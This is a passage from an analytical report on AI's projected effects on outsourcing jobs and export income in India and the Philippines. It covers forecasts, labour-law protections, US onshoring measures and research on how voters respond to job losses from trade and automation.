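| Crisil | July 2026 | Growth of 1–3% in FY27 and 2–4% in FY28 | Clients renegotiate prices and delay spending |
| Kotak | August 2026 | Largest companies grow 0–2% from the June to the September quarter | Large suppliers bear most of the AI price cuts |
| CLSA | August 2026 | Mid- to high-single-digit growth by FY31 | New AI work outweighs price cuts by FY30 |
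| Nomura | December 2026 | Faster growth in FY28 and possibly again in FY29 | Price cuts ease and AI work expands |

Only Kotak's forecast period has ended. Infosys's revenue rose by about 1.2% between the two quarters, within Kotak's range.

Earlier forecasts were too optimistic. Crisil's *IT services cos revenue growth to plunge 700-900 bps in fiscal 2024* (March 2023) predicted revenue growth of 10% to 12% for FY24. A year later, Crisil (2024) put it at about 6%. The staffing company TeamLease Digital expected the workforce to grow by 7% to 8%, according to Outlook Business' *GenAI is Coming for Indian Tech Jobs* (c. 2024).

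Crisil's Aditya Jhaver said there had been virtually no meaningful net additions to IT headcount over the previous two years, compared with about 96,000 in FY23. In Deccan Chronicle's *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (2026), he predicted that even double-digit revenue growth would not restore the old rate of hiring. With AI, he said, five or six people might do work that once required ten.

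### Predictions of collapse

The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla made the most extreme prediction. In February 2026, he said that IT and BPO services would disappear "almost certainly within the next five years" (Business Today, *‘IT, BPO services will disappear in the next 5 yrs’*, 2026). At a summit in India, he said outsourcing could be gone by 2030 (Business Today, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

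Neither report gives a calculation of costs or demand to support Khosla's prediction. For 90% of jobs to disappear in five years, headcount would have to fall by 37% a year. India's technology sector added about 135,000 jobs in FY26. The decline could still start late and accelerate as AI agents improve, but multi-year contracts and clients' caution about live systems make his deadline look too early.

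Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, according to Fortune, so he has a financial interest in AI replacing this labour. He also thinks India could become the world's largest exporter of AI-based goods and services within 15 years. In that case, the country could keep its export income while losing the jobs that now produce it.

The same month, the American firm Citrini Research published a scenario written as if it were a report from June 2028. In it, an AI coding agent costs little more than the electricity it uses, and clients cancel more and more contracts with TCS, Infosys and Wipro through 2027. The rupee falls by 18% against the dollar in four months, and by early 2028 India has begun preliminary talks with the IMF. Mudgill (2026) notes in *Contract cancellations at TCS, Infosys, Wipro, ghost GDP and S&P 500* that Citrini was certain some of its scenarios would not happen.

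Indian IT shares fell to a 30-month low after the report, but much of the decline may have come earlier. Kadam (2026) measured the 22% fall from 4 February, almost three weeks before the report. The trading firm Citadel Securities argued that Citrini had misunderstood economic fundamentals and how fast businesses adopt technology, according to Fortune (2026).

The rupee weakened in 2026, though not for the reason in Citrini's scenario. By May, a dollar cost 96 rupees, up from 84 a year earlier, according to The Core's *India’s Leadership Should Hit The Road, Now* (2026). That 12.5% fall in the rupee's dollar value came amid a war in the Middle East and an energy shock, while software exports were still growing. bne IntelliNews' *India's depreciating currency a symptom of structural problems for New Delhi* attributes a smaller part of the fall to foreign investors selling Indian shares, partly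 because India has few listed AI companies. The scenario places most of its contract cancellations in 2027, so its central claim remains untested.

### The Philippine estimate of 300,000

In August 2024, the outsourcing adviser Avasant estimated that AI could eliminate up to 300,000 Philippine BPO jobs within five years. It also expected up to 100,000 new roles in work such as training algorithms and preparing data, according to Slashdot's *The World's Call Center Capital Is Gripped by AI Fever*. If both maximums were reached, the net loss would be 200,000 jobs, or 11% of the industry's 2024 workforce. Davao Today's *AI agents to wipe out call center industry* later quoted an academic who described the 300,000 as a net loss.

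The industry added about 70,000 jobs in 2025, so the forecast has not come true yet. Employment would have to fall by almost 4% a year from 2025 to 2029 to end 200,000 below its 2024 level. Avasant's two figures may not include growth in ordinary customer service, in which case the industry could lose 300,000 existing jobs while total employment fell by less than 200,000. In IBPAP's slower scenario, the industry has a net loss of only about 40,000 jobs between 2025 and 2028.

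William Emmanuel Yu, a technology executive quoted by Davao Today, estimated that AI had already automated about 25% of call-centre activities, including writing summaries after calls. Employment did not fall by a quarter, probably because most agents do many tasks and companies won new work.

A fall in new business may be a warning sign. Jones (2026) reports in *Index Insider* that the annual value of BPO contracts worldwide fell by 14% in 2025, though it began to stabilise late in the year. The Philippine industry's revenue rose by 5% that year, but some of that revenue came from contracts signed earlier.

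### Forecasts of growth

CLSA found no evidence that AI had caused a major fall in large contracts or in big companies' IT budgets. It expects AI to reduce revenue at first and then to create enough new work to outweigh the price cuts. Some of that work could come from projects that used to cost too much. An insurer would not pay $100,000 for a software change worth $80,000 to it, but it might buy the change if AI cut the price to $60,000.

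Nomura also thinks clients will still need suppliers to connect AI tools to their own systems. It estimates that AI accounts for about 10% of the sector's business and could reach 15% to 20% by the end of FY28. However, a higher AI share does not guarantee growth, because other revenue may shrink. For example, a supplier might earn $10 from AI and $90 from other work that shrinks by 4% a year. After two years, the other work would bring in $83. Total revenue would fall from $100 to $98 if AI made up 15% of the new total, or rise to $104 if it made up 20%.

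Whether revenue growth preserves jobs depends on how much productivity rises. If five or six people can do the work of ten, as Jhaver suggests, clients must buy 67% to 100% more work to keep everyone employed. If prices are stable and revenue grows 7% a year, that takes about eight to ten years. In NITI Aayog's jobs roadmap, BCG's observations of more than 35 pilot accounts suggest an overall productivity gain of only 10% to 20% in software development. Growth at the same rate could offset that gain within three years. But the pilots predate the AI agents of 2026.

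A separate NITI Aayog roadmap, published in February 2026, sets a goal of $750 billion to $850 billion in technology revenue by 2035, up from about $265 billion. NITI Aayog calculated this goal from the share of GDP it wants the sector to have, so it is not a forecast. On the current path, it expects $500 billion to $580 billion, including $100 billion to $120 billion from expansion into areas such as AI agents, software products and data centres. Revenue would still roughly double, but software products and data centres need far fewer workers per dollar of revenue than outsourcing does, so jobs could grow much more slowly.

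Avasant's *Philippines* (2026) describes the Philippine industry as facing an "existential crisis" but lists services it could sell instead, including monitoring AI models, rating their answers for training, multilingual support and healthcare administration. Avasant also sees potential clients in Japan and the Gulf states.

Avasant, which sells advice to companies seeking new business, says several of these services have global markets worth more than $1 billion each. The Philippines employs about 40% of the world's outsourced customer service workforce, according to a World Bank estimate in Manila Bulletin (2025). If the country won that share of a $1 billion market, it would earn $400 million. At that share, it would need 20 such markets to replace $8 billion, a fifth of the industry's current revenue.

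NITI Aayog expects software that translates speech and softens accents to bring more customer service work to India. That could come at the Philippines' expense, because the same software could weaken its advantage in spoken English.

### The cost of a 20% fall in revenue

A 20% fall would be far smaller than Khosla predicts, but still a severe shock. The table is based on a 20% fall in revenue, exports and jobs. India's GDP is around $4 trillion, according to Outlook Business, and the Philippines' is about $500 billion, calculated from the industry's revenue and its reported share of GDP.

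| Effect of a 20% fall | India | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Industry revenue before the fall | $315 billion (FY26) | $40.3 billion (2025) |
| Revenue lost | $63 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Revenue lost as a share of GDP | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Export income lost | $41 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Share of all goods and services exports | about 5% | about 6% |
| Jobs lost | 1.19 million | 378,000 |
| Share of national employment | less than 0.3% | 0.75% |

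India's lost export income is 20% of the $203.7 billion recorded in the balance of payments. The Philippine figure treats all industry revenue as exports, so it is probably too high. The shares of total exports assume that exports equal about 21% of GDP in India and 25% in the Philippines.

Foreign earnings fall by a larger percentage than employment because outsourcing workers bring in much more money than the average worker. India's technology sector earns about $53,000 per worker, while the country's GDP per worker is less than $10,000. The Philippine figures are about $21,300 and $10,000. Outsourcing companies also sell most of their work abroad, whereas most farmers, shopkeepers and builders serve customers at home.

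India's 8 million technology services workers make up less than 2% of its workforce, since NITI Aayog's jobs roadmap mentions 400 million informal workers alone. The roadmap gives their share as 13%, which cannot be right and would make the employment loss look much larger.

The industry's reported shares of GDP appear to use total revenue, but GDP counts only the value that businesses add, after subtracting what they buy from other companies. The direct fall in GDP would therefore be smaller than 1.6%, before counting any effect on other businesses.

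Export revenue and jobs also may not fall together. If clients take work away, a country loses both. If suppliers automate the work and keep their prices, 378,000 Filipinos could lose their jobs while export revenue stays the same. More of that revenue would then go to AI vendors and the owners of the outsourcing companies. Most Philippine contact centres are foreign-owned, according to Manila Bulletin. If clients instead win a 20% price cut for the same work, the country loses a fifth of its revenue from that work before anyone loses a job.

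### How the losses would spread

India buys more goods from abroad than it sells, and service exports cover much of the difference. *India’s Services Edge in the Age of Geopolitical Turbulences* (Venkatesh, 2026) describes the country's services surplus as a cushion against oil shocks. India's current-account deficit, the gap between what it pays and earns abroad, has recently been about 1% of GDP. Losing $41 billion of exports would roughly double the deficit if nothing else changed.

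The central bank could sell foreign currency reserves for a time, or the rupee could fall. A weaker rupee makes fuel and other imports more expensive for everyone, including people with no connection to outsourcing. As the rupee fell in 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked Indians to save energy and avoid buying gold or travelling abroad.

A weaker currency also limits the damage. When a dollar rises from 84 to 96 rupees, a worker paid 84,000 rupees a month costs a foreign client $875 instead of $1,000, which makes it harder for AI to undercut the worker on price. According to ThePrint, the weaker rupee and new trade agreements should help Indian manufacturers compete with those in China, Vietnam and Bangladesh. But factories take time to build and may not need a software tester's skills.

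The loss would also reduce domestic spending. Suppose $5 billion of the $8.1 billion lost in the Philippines had gone to local workers and businesses, and each dollar of local income generates another 40 cents through domestic spending. Domestic income would fall by $5 billion / (1 − 0.4) = $8.3 billion, or about 1.7% of GDP. Governments would collect less tax on wages, profits and purchases just as more people needed retraining or financial support.

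Outsourcing jobs are concentrated in a few cities, so the effects there would be much larger than the national averages. Davao alone has about 85,000 BPO workers, and a 20% cut would eliminate 17,000 jobs. Restaurants, drivers and landlords who depend on those wages would lose income too. If each lost BPO job led to the loss of one other job, the national loss would double to 756,000 jobs, or 1.5% of Philippine employment.

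ThePrint links slower IT growth to weaker consumer spending and softer property prices in India's IT cities. It may overstate the sector's role in the wider slowdown, because it also says IT exports created a million middle-class jobs a year, far more than the whole technology sector added in FY26. Property demand could still weaken without layoffs, because a graduate who never gets an IT job is unlikely to take out a mortgage on a flat in Bengaluru.

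Many displaced workers would find other jobs, but probably at lower pay. Contact centres offer decent wages to Filipinos without a university education and let them work without leaving the country, according to Infinity Compliance's *AI’s impact on Philippines, the world’s call center capital*. If an agent earning $400 a month takes a shop job at $240, their income falls by 40%, but unemployment does not rise. Others might work abroad and send money home, which would replace some of the lost foreign currency but separate them from their families. In India, where about nine in ten workers are informal, a displaced worker's next job may also lack a regular contract and employer benefits.

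## Public opinion and government policy on AI and offshore jobs

Most Indians in a 2026 survey were enthusiastic about AI, even though more than half thought it could take over their own jobs. The polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults online in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April, including about 1,000 in India. Of the Indian respondents, 79% said AI made them excited and 63% said it made them nervous. Respondents could agree with both statements, and at least 42% did (79 + 63 − 100).

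Among Indian respondents, 78% expected AI to change how they do their jobs within five years, 58% thought it could replace them, and 65% expected it to improve the national economy. If the same people answered the last two questions, at least 23% thought that AI could take their job and would also be good for India's economy. People who fear losing their jobs to AI therefore do not necessarily oppose it, at least while the loss is still hypothetical.

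### Who answers the surveys

Online surveys in India over-represent educated people in cities, and a larger online sample would not correct this. Suresh Ramalingam, who heads Ipsos in India, said the results reflected people of a higher socio-economic class and gave a more urban view. The bias could be large. If people like the respondents made up a third of Indian adults, and only 40% of other adults were excited about AI, the national figure would be 53% instead of the survey's 79%.

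Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) draws on face-to-face interviews with a nationally representative sample of Indians early that year. Only 14% had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans. In the Ipsos online survey a year later, 82% of Indian respondents said they understood what AI was. The questions differ and awareness has probably grown, but the gap is too wide for the Ipsos respondents to represent the whole country.

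The bias matters less for outsourcing than for farming, since most outsourcing staff are urban and educated. But a sample of 1,000 Indians contains too few of them to report their answers separately, so Ipsos's 58% does not measure what software testers or call-centre agents expect.

Neither survey included the Philippines. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of AI data, finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and the most willing to trust their own governments to regulate it. But the only Southeast Asian countries in the Ipsos survey were Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. None of them depends on contact centres as the Philippines does, so their optimism is weak evidence of what Filipinos think.

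Americans are much more negative about AI than Indians. In an Ipsos survey, 71% of Indian respondents agreed that AI's potential benefits to society far outweigh its environmental costs, compared with 34% of Americans. In Pew's surveys, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 44% trusted their country to regulate it effectively, compared with 89% of Indians. The Indian figure is high given how few people there knew much about AI, and opinions based on so little information could change quickly.

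Americans also dislike AI chatbots, the form of AI that competes most directly with call centres in Manila. In Fierce Network's *FCC wants to crack down on offshore call centers*, Roger Entner, whose firm Recon Analytics surveyed more than 75,000 people, called consumers' satisfaction with the chatbots "atrocious". The companies that choose between chatbots and contact centres are happier with AI. In another survey, 71% of business decision-makers reported better outcomes from their telecoms providers' use of it.

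### What the two governments spend and promise

India has committed far more money to developing AI than to helping workers adjust to it. In March 2024, the cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. About 44% was for computing power and less than 9%, roughly 8.8 billion rupees, was for skills. The skills budget comes to about 1,500 rupees for each of the 5.95 million people in the technology sector. Most of it pays for university courses and training labs, which would do little for mid-career workers, such as software testers, who lose their jobs.

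India has no law specifically on AI. In its governance guidelines of November 2025, the electronics and IT ministry advised against passing one for now and relied on existing laws and voluntary measures. In February 2026, the government hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where one of seven working groups dealt with human capital, including retraining. The summit's declaration is voluntary, so it gives Indian workers no right to notice, compensation or training. The national training programme that NITI Aayog proposed in its jobs roadmap is also only a recommendation and has no budget.

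The Philippine government also treats AI mainly as an opportunity. Its trade department published a national AI roadmap and opened an accompanying research centre in July 2024, and its science department planned to spend about 2.6 billion pesos (roughly $45 million) on AI projects by 2028. A law passed in 2024 supports apprenticeships and other training inside companies. It was not written for AI, but it could help with the loss of beginners' tasks if contact centres use it.

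A 2023 bill in the Philippine House of Representatives would have restricted the use of AI to replace workers, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in June 2025. At the World Economic Forum in January 2024, Martin Romualdez, then Speaker of the House, said the Philippines would propose a regional legal framework for AI when it chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2026. ASEAN decides by consensus, and its 2024 guide to AI governance is voluntary. Even a binding regional law would not govern an American company's decision on whether to renew a contract in Manila.

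### What the law gives a worker who loses a job

The strongest protection in both countries comes from ordinary labour law. The Philippine Labor Code allows an employer to dismiss people because of "labor-saving devices", which would presumably include an AI agent. The employer must give the workers and the labour department a month's written notice and pay each worker at least a month's salary for every year of service. If the employer cuts staff to prevent losses, the minimum is half a month's salary for every year of service.

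A call-centre agent with six years' service would receive six months' pay if laid off because of automation, but only three months' pay if laid off to prevent losses. Employers therefore have a reason to attribute job cuts to poor business instead of AI, although they must be able to prove the losses. Workers who resign receive nothing, and the law does not require employers to compensate applicants they would have hired without AI.

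India's Industrial Relations Code, in force since November 2025, requires employers to give workers with at least a year's service a month's notice of dismissal, or a month's pay instead. Employers must also pay these workers 15 days' pay for each year of service. They contribute another 15 days' pay per dismissed worker to a retraining fund, which passes the money to that worker. Compensation and retraining money together come to about three and a half months' pay for a worker dismissed after six years.

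Many IT employees may not qualify for the code's protections. It excludes all managers, and supervisors who earn more than 18,000 rupees a month, and companies and unions have long disagreed about whether software engineers count as "workers". Indian suppliers are reportedly cutting people with 5 to 12 years' experience, many of whom lead small teams. Whether the code protects them depends on how this dispute is resolved.

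### What organised workers ask for

Unions and labour associations in both countries have focused far more on how companies dismiss people than on whether companies should use AI. When TCS announced its layoffs in 2025, NITES, an association of IT employees based in Pune, and KITU, a union in the state of Karnataka, complained to labour officials. They accused the company of pushing people to resign and ignoring the legal procedure for layoffs. A company could address most of these complaints by giving proper notice and compensation, and still automate the work.

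In the Philippines, the BPO Industry Employees' Network (BIEN) mainly opposes arbitrary dismissal and long periods without pay, according to its leader, Mylene Cabalona. The Center for Trade Union and Human Rights (CTUHR), a Philippine research and advocacy group, comes closer to treating AI as a problem in itself. In *US call center bill a threat to Pinoy BPO employees*, CTUHR describes AI and American protectionism as threats to the same jobs and urges the government to prepare for both.

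The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a large union whose members include call-centre staff, wants American customers to have the right to ask for a human representative. Its president, Claude Cummings Jr., said in a statement reported by Fierce Network that offshoring and companies' use of AI agents to cut costs both threaten good customer service and call-centre jobs. The right to a human representative would also help Filipino call-centre workers, but only if the representative could be in the Philippines.

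### American measures against offshore call centres

American politicians have begun to oppose AI and overseas call center agents together. When Senators Jim Justice, a Republican, and Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025, Justice said people who call for help shouldn't have to deal with "AI robots" or with someone on the other side of the world (Office of Senator Justice, *Senator Justice, Senator Gallego Introduce Bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Act*, 2025).

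The proposed Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 would require employers to give the US Department of Labor 120 days' notice before moving call-centre work abroad. The department would put those employers on a public list and make them ineligible for federal grants and guaranteed loans. An employer could leave the list by bringing the work back and employing at least as many people as the foreign centre had, according to *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025), from Senator Gallego's office. Replacing 500 people in Cebu with 100 Americans and an AI agent would not meet that condition. But the list would not deter an employer from closing the Cebu centre and automating all the work unless the employer was already on it.

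A year after the bill became law, companies would also have to disclose an agent's location at the start of each call and offer a transfer to someone in the United States.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone, cable and internet companies, is considering similar rules. Its three members voted unanimously in March 2026 to begin the process, and the formal proposal, the FCC's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026), appeared on 23 April. It would limit the share of customer service calls that companies may send abroad. Companies would also have to tell callers when an agent is outside the United States, transfer them to an American agent on request, and keep certain transactions in the country. Foreign agents would have to be proficient in American Standard English.

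The FCC is considering a limit on the share of calls that foreign call centers can handle. It gave 30% as an example and asked for comments on that figure, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *FCC Proposes Sweeping Rules on Foreign Call Centers* (2026). The FCC also asked whether to phase the limit in and whether to count incoming and outgoing calls separately.

The proposed rules would cover the broadband customer in Ohio who was charged twice, because her provider is a communications company. If the FCC required American staff to handle payment information, the agent in Manila could no longer check her account, however good the agent's English was. A bank or an online shop could still send the same kind of complaint to Manila, since the proposals focus on companies the FCC regulates.

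Some American politicians want to tax outsourcing. In September 2025, Senator Bernie Moreno proposed the HIRE Act, which would charge companies a 25% tax on payments to foreign suppliers for work that benefits American consumers. The bill would also stop companies from deducting those payments from their taxable income.

| Measure | Work affected | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Call centres in any industry | In committee since July 2025; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
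| FCC onshoring rules | Customer service for communications companies | Proposed in March 2026; still pending in November |
| HIRE Act | Outsourced services in general, including software | Introduced in September 2025; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it |

The two bills will expire if they do not pass before the current Congress ends, because bills do not carry over into a new one. The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day senators introduced it, and a House version followed two weeks later. The tracking site wtfvote.us lists no later action on the act in the Senate. Supporters could reintroduce either bill in 2027.

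The FCC's rules are the more immediate threat because they do not need a vote in Congress, but they may not survive a legal challenge. Five American telecoms associations told the FCC in June that it has no authority to impose them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Telecom Industry Opposes FCC Proposal to Onshore Call Centers* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, agrees. Its *Reply Comments on Onshoring FCC* (Crenshaw, 2026) says the FCC named a dozen possible legal bases and that no other comment offered a meaningful defence of any of them. The Chamber opposes the rules, so its account of the comments is not neutral.

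### How India and the Philippines replied

The Philippine response was slow at first. In August 2025, IBPAP said only that it was following the progress of the Senate bill (Manila Bulletin, *Philippine call centers at risk as US protectionist push grows*, 2025). Two months later, Cebu congressman Duke Frasco accused the trade department of taking no concrete action (Palaubsanon, *DTI urged to help keep BPOs here*, 2025). In Panay News' *Gov’t ready to aid BPO sector vs US protectionist policies*, an official promised to help companies as in the past and advised them to look beyond the United States. Finding new clients would take years, and many of those clients could use the same AI agents instead.

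On 18 May 2026, IBPAP and two American business groups, the American Chamber of Commerce of the Philippines and the US-ASEAN Business Council, filed a joint paper responding to the FCC. They argued that companies route calls by skill and availability, so a geographic limit would raise costs and could make service worse. They said offshore centres follow the same scripts, security rules and quality targets as American ones, and face financial penalties if they fail to meet these standards. They also rejected the FCC's link between foreign call centres and illegal automated calls, as GMA News' *Philippine BPO group pushes back on US plan* reported.

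Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, made a similar case for India in a letter of 29 May. He warned of higher costs for customers and less support in languages other than English (Larkin 2026, *India-Based Call Center Group Pushes Back Against Proposed FCC Rules*). Nasscom suggested that the FCC pursue scam callers directly and leave companies free to choose where they hire.

None of these arguments protects the workers from AI. An American telecoms company can oppose the 30% limit to keep its contact centre in Manila, then replace that centre with an AI agent when the contract ends. The industry's allies in Washington want to be free to choose the cheapest way of answering calls, and Filipino workers may not remain the cheapest option.

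The FCC's rules would hurt the Philippines more than India, because telephone support is a much larger part of its industry. A tax on outsourcing would hurt India more, because it sells far more software work. The United States took 54.1% of India's IT and outsourcing exports in the Indian central bank's survey, or about $120 billion in FY26. If the HIRE Act's tax applied to all of that and clients bought the same amount, they would pay about $30 billion a year in tax.

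### How onshoring rules could speed up automation

A tax on offshore work also raises the price that an AI agent has to beat. In the earlier contact-centre example, the AI cost $1.00 per attempt and resolved 60% of contacts, so it saved money only if a human contact cost more than $1.67. The offshore agent cost $1.50 and kept the job. A 25% tax would raise that cost to $1.88, and the client would save money by using the AI first:

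$1.00 + 0.40 × $1.88 = $1.75

An American agent at $5.63 would still cost three times as much as the taxed offshore agent. In this example, the tax would eliminate more than half of the offshore jobs without bringing any back to the United States.

A limit on calls answered abroad could have the same result. A hypothetical broadband company that receives a million calls a month and sends 70% of them abroad could meet a 30% limit either by hiring Americans to answer 400,000 more calls or by giving those calls to an AI agent.

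| Invented company | Calls answered offshore | Calls answered in the US | Calls answered by AI | Offshore share of all calls | Offshore share of calls answered by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the limit | 700,000 | 300,000 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| AI takes 400,000 calls | 300,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 30% | 50% |
| AI takes 571,000 calls | 129,000 | 300,000 | 571,000 | 13% | 30% |

No American would gain a job, whichever calls the FCC counted. If it counted every call, the company would comply in the second case. If it counted only calls answered by people, the company would have to move to the third case, and Manila would lose more than four-fifths of its calls.

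Rules that restrict foreign staff more than they restrict AI give companies a reason to automate earlier than wages alone would justify. The AI would still need to be good enough to handle enough of the calls, and customers who dislike chatbots might leave. The right to a human representative proposed by the Communications Workers of America (CWA) would also limit the effect.

### Whom workers could blame

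American restrictions could reduce offshore hiring before they become law, because clients may postpone expansion in the Philippines while they wait to see what the US government does. Punongbayan made this argument in The Straits Times and called for separate research on this effect and on automation. If a client's hesitation led a supplier to drop plans to hire 500 people in Cebu, no one would be dismissed, and potential applicants would not know that the jobs had been planned or whether AI or the FCC was the reason they were dropped.

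Some companies are already bringing work back without a new rule requiring it. The cable company Charter Communications planned to move call-centre jobs to the United States from Cox Communications, which it was buying, and the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, welcomed the plan. A call-centre worker abroad who lost work through such a move could reasonably blame American politics. If Charter later used AI for some of the calls, politics and AI would each be partly to blame.

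Philippine suppliers and American companies both have reasons to prefer one explanation for job losses over another. A Philippine supplier that blames Washington avoids questions about its own use of AI. An American company that automates its foreign calls can tell its regulator that it has reduced offshoring. Frasco criticized his own country's trade department, while the Philippine outsourcing executive Mae Caluya worried about the American plan in The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026). A worker who hears all of this in the month they are dismissed may be angry with the United States, the government in Manila or the employer, and give AI little thought.

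The FCC's rules would not cover banks or online shops. If contact centres lost work mainly from telecoms clients, the American proposals would therefore be the likelier cause. Similar losses from banks and online shops would suggest AI or weak demand.

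## How large job losses could affect political support for AI development

Neither India nor the Philippines has yet lost a large part of its outsourcing work to AI, so no one knows how voters there would respond. The closest evidence comes mostly from richer countries, where researchers have studied elections after people lost jobs to imports or robots and have asked people to imagine losing work to AI. Only one of the studies below includes India and none includes the Philippines, so any conclusions drawn from them about the two countries are inferences.

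### Votes after Chinese import competition

China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and many American factories that made competing goods shrank or closed. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) studied how politics changed in the areas that lost jobs. The researchers weighted the growth of Chinese imports in each industry by the industry's share of local employment, so a town that made furniture would score higher than one that depended on a hospital. They counted only the import growth that came from China's rising capacity to export, not from American demand.

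The table compares areas at the 75th percentile of exposure to these imports with areas at the 25th.

| Outcome | Period | Difference in the more exposed areas |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of electing a Republican to Congress | 2002–2010 | +11.8 percentage points |
| Republican share of the congressional vote | 2002–2010 | No clear change |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2008 | +0.9 points |
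| Turnout among registered voters | 2002–2010 | +2.6 points |
| Donations from left-wing donors | 2002–2010 | +35% |
| Donations from moderate donors | 2002–2010 | No clear change |
| Donations from right-wing donors | 2002–2010 | +23% |

The first figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about zero to 23 points. The estimates for the presidential vote and right-wing donors narrowly miss significance at the 5% level. Republicans won more seats without a larger share of the vote, apparently because they gained votes in competitive districts and lost them in safe ones.

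Exposed areas that were mostly white became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while exposed areas where most residents belonged to minorities became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both.

The political reaction was also slow. Most of the import surge was over by 2008, but it had no visible effect on which party won seats in Congress until the 2010 election. If large job losses in Manila or Bengaluru drew little political reaction for a few years, that would therefore be weak evidence that voters had accepted the losses.

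Autor and colleagues suggest that trade with China had strong political effects because job losses fell on particular places and groups, especially less-educated men. Outsourcing jobs also cluster in a few cities, but Bengaluru and Manila offer far more alternative work than a town with one large factory, and many of the staff are young and educated. American politicians could also promise tariffs on Chinese goods, whereas Philippine politicians cannot put a tariff on an AI agent that an American company uses to serve American customers.

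### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, measured how exposed individuals were to automation. They estimated which jobs a person with a given education and background would probably have held in the same region before robots spread, then combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots.

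Suppose a person would have had a 60% chance of working on an assembly line, with an automatability score of 0.9, and a 40% chance of working in a shop, with a score of 0.4. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, and the person counts as more exposed in a country that is installing robots quickly. Using people's current jobs would have missed those who had already lost their jobs to robots.

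People at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to a summary by Bocconi University, where the study's three researchers work. Average support for these parties was only about 5%, so this is a large difference. More exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy. The study covers 13 countries from 1999 to 2015 and also found a smaller increase in support for the radical left, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*.

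Europe's radical-right parties campaigned mainly against immigration and the European Union, and hardly at all against robots. Automation can therefore strengthen an extreme party, or help to bring down a government, without leading people to vote against the technology.

Stanig suspects that the reaction was right-wing partly because unions had declined. In a separate study of 15 western European countries, Anelli and co-authors found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots, as jobs moved from unionised industries to less unionised ones. Call-centre workers in the Philippines have almost no unions, so they could back whichever politician first addresses their discontent.

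The European results concern factory robots in countries that already had radical-right parties and where the companies that gained from automation were often local. Colantone thinks governments can compensate workers more easily for automation than for import competition, because the companies that adopt robots are successful and create wealth that could be redistributed. When AI replaces a contact centre in Cebu, much of the gain may go to an American client and an American AI company, which the Philippine government has little power to tax.

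### Blaming foreigners for automation

Americans generally like new technology, even when they worry that it will eliminate jobs. In *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, Wu (2023) used a survey experiment to examine how they deal with this conflict. Wu argues that instead of restricting the technology, they turn to policies against outgroups, such as foreigners, that they believe would protect wages and employment.

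Data from the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey of voters, show a similar pattern. Workers in occupations at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and to want tighter limits on immigration. This held even for people in jobs that imports barely affect, such as teachers and waiters. The survey compares different people at one time, so it cannot prove that automation caused their views. Few respondents had automation in mind, since only three of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology.

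In *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2025) asked 6,000 people in the United States and Canada to judge scenarios in which AI or offshoring changed prices and employment. Respondents preferred AI to offshoring and cared about prices at least as much as jobs. An American company that replaces its Manila contact centre with an AI agent may therefore meet less opposition at home than it did when it moved the work to Manila.

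The AI that replaces workers in India and the Philippines will often come from a foreign company. A Filipino who loses a job to an American company's AI could blame both the technology and a foreigner. That might make AI an easier political target in the Philippines than in the United States, but no experiment has tested this.

People could also blame job losses on migrants from other Indian states. In July 2024, the cabinet of Karnataka, the state that includes Bengaluru, approved a bill that would have reserved half of management jobs and 70% of other jobs in private companies for local people. It suspended the bill within days, after employers objected. Similar bills could return if entry-level IT jobs became much scarcer.

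### Survey experiments on AI and jobs

Warnings about automation have had little effect on what people want governments to do. In three experiments reported in *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang found that making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it, nor did it reduce their opposition to globalisation.

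Zhang and Anil Menon surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They told three groups that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. The warnings made people slightly more worried but barely changed their support for retraining, a universal basic income or other policies, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly, perhaps because respondents found it more believable.

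Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found larger effects that did not last. In October and November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, while a control group read nothing.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, but it did not make people more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements made them about 3 points less willing. Almost 43% of all respondents said they would sign one of three petitions, but only about 3% did. About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 people again and found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

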